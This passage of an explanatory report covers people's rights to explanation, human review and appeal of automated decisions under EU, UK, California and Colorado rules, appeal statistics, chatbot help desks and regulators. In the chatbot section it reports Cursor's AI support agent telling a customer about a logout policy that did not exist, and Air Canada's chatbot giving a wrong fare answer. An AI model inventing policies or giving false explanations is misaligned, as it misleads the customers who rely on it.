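The Digital Services Act has the most complete sequence of explanation, human review and appeal. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied, and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform under Article 20, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which usually charges the user little or nothing and should normally decide within 90 days.

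The UK Act loosened the limits on when organisations may leave significant decisions to a machine, keeping tight restrictions mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. People therefore depend more on the safeguards that apply after a decision. Since June 2026, UK organisations must also give people a way to complain about how their data is used, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

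California's rules and Colorado's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply only if the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid offering an appeal by having a person make the original decision in this way. This is a good incentive as long as someone checks that the person is really involved.

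Colorado's law covers even systems that only guide or assist a decision, if they affect the outcome. Governor Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it replaces the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information, a correction or a review. It must keep its records for three years.

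The state's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Under the October draft, an output would be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the result. Crenshaw objects that an employee may independently reach the same conclusion as the system. That is true, but the company could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Only the company has that evidence, so an applicant who had to prove the system's influence would rarely succeed.

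The draft would also entitle people to see their own score or ranking. Crenshaw warns that they could use it to infer how a model works, but a single score reveals far less than repeated what-if tests would. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups asked Colorado for stronger rules.

Colorado's law has large gaps. It does not count activities involving fraud-prevention technology as consequential decisions, and it covers work only where it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. An Uber driver who is an independent contractor and loses his account because of suspected fraud would probably have no right to a review. Individuals also cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making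 Technology*. He has said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Someone whose request for a review gets no answer can report it but cannot force a response.

### How many people appeal and how many win

Few people appeal, and those who do often win. The clearest figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. These insurers often require patients to request approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, they made nearly 53 million decisions on these requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and about 81% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded. The figures include refusals made without AI.

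The 81% covers only refusals that people appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs alleged that an algorithm for predicting how long patients would need care had an error rate of 90%, because patients won about nine out of ten appeals. But they also estimated that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

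People who appeal are not a random sample. They are more likely to have strong evidence, a doctor who is willing to help, or a treatment they urgently need. If a is the share of refusals that people appeal, w the share of appeals they win, and u the unknown share of the other refusals that a review would reverse, then

share of all refusals that a review would reverse = a × w + (1 − a) × u

For Medicare Advantage, this is 0.115 × 0.81 + 0.885 × u. The result is about 9% if none of the other refusals would be reversed and about 98% if all of them would be. The appeal figures alone are consistent with any value in that range.

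An insurer or regulator can narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If a thorough review of 400 reversed 80, about 20% of unappealed refusals would be reversible, give or take 4 percentage points. Including appealed cases, about 27% of all refusals would then be reversible, or 1.1 million a year. That is much less than 81%, but most of the patients with reversible refusals would never have appealed.

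A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in because contesting the appeal was expensive. The patient needed the appeal in both cases, but only some reversals point to a fault in the system.

Disputes with online platforms show a similar pattern. The European Commission says that users have challenged about 165 million platform decisions through internal complaints since 2024, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Far fewer disputes reach outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The two rates are not directly comparable, because users who go to an outside body have usually already lost an internal complaint. Some users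 also win by default, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest bodies, can decide in their favor if the platform does not send it the disputed content.

A low success rate for appeals doesn't prove that the original decisions were accurate. If Ana's lender rejected every appeal, the rate would be zero whether its original refusals were right or wrong.

These figures are still mildly encouraging for someone deciding whether to appeal, because they show that organisations do change decisions, and an appeal often costs little. But a person's chances depend on whether she has something specific to correct or add.

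### Help desks run by chatbots

People who need help with an AI product, or from a company that uses AI for support, often start with a chatbot. It can find an order or explain a form at any hour. It becomes an obstacle when it gives a wrong answer, or when it can't solve the problem and doesn't transfer them to a person.

The best-known case on wrong chatbot answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the airline would not reduce the fare after the trip. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada refused.

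Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

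The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned what a company told a customer about its own prices. A user who relies on a general chatbot's advice about tax or medicine has a weaker case, because the provider usually warns that answers may be wrong and is not describing its own service. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation. Without it, he would have had to prove what the chatbot wrote some other way, so it is worth saving any answer you intend to rely on.

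A company can lose customers, as well as having to pay damages, when its AI gives a false explanation. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Cursor's AI support agent told a user that this was a new policy, but no such policy existed. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected the answer and apologised.

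Some rules let people reach a human instead of a chatbot. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as platforms, to offer users a contact channel that does not rely solely on automated tools. Since June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has set a similar requirement for remote financial services, and the person who responds must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract.

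Reaching a person helps only if that person can act. The company should send the employee the whole conversation, so that the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again, and should let the employee issue a refund or restore an account. It should also let customers ask for a person at any point. If they must first fail three times with a chatbot, people who are upset, ill or unsure how to describe their problem will give up.

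Companies often judge support chatbots by the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without an employee. This measure has the same flaw as counting appeals. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations end with the chatbot, and a follow-up survey shows that 200 of those customers still had their problem. The containment rate is 80%, but the chatbot solved only 60% of the problems. A company that looks only at the containment rate would count the 200 customers who gave up as successes.

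### Outside bodies, regulators and courts

If the organisation won't change its decision, the person needs an independent review, and an ombudsman is often the easiest option. In the UK, a customer who complains to a financial firm can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the firm rejects the complaint or does not settle it within eight weeks. The service is free, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Ana would send the ombudsman the refusal, her evidence and the lender's reply. The lender would have to produce its case record, and would find it hard to defend itself if it hadn't kept one.

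A data protection authority can order an organisation to disclose or correct data, and can fine it, but doesn't award compensation. Its cases can take years, particularly if they cross a border. A court can award compensation, but a lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth. The Dun & Bradstreet dispute, about a phone contract for €10 a month, reached the CJEU.

People also have to know there is something to complain about. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee described the law that applies to AI as patchy and confused, and concluded that gaps in it will leave some people without redress.

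Part of the problem is that no single body is in charge. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, a report on the committee's February 2026 hearing. A rejected job applicant who suspects that software discriminated against her might have a data protection complaint, an equality claim and an employment dispute over one decision. Each authority may consider only its own part, or send her to another.

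The committee also criticised how easily large AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations are often smaller and less able to find or prevent faults. If a system rejects a job applicant, the employer she complains to may be unable to fix it, and she has no contract with the developer that could.

In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, and for responsibility to fall on those best placed to prevent harm. The government had two months to respond. A single regulator would at least give people one place to send complaints, but it would need enough staff to investigate them. The regulators at the February hearing said a lack of resources was their greatest difficulty.
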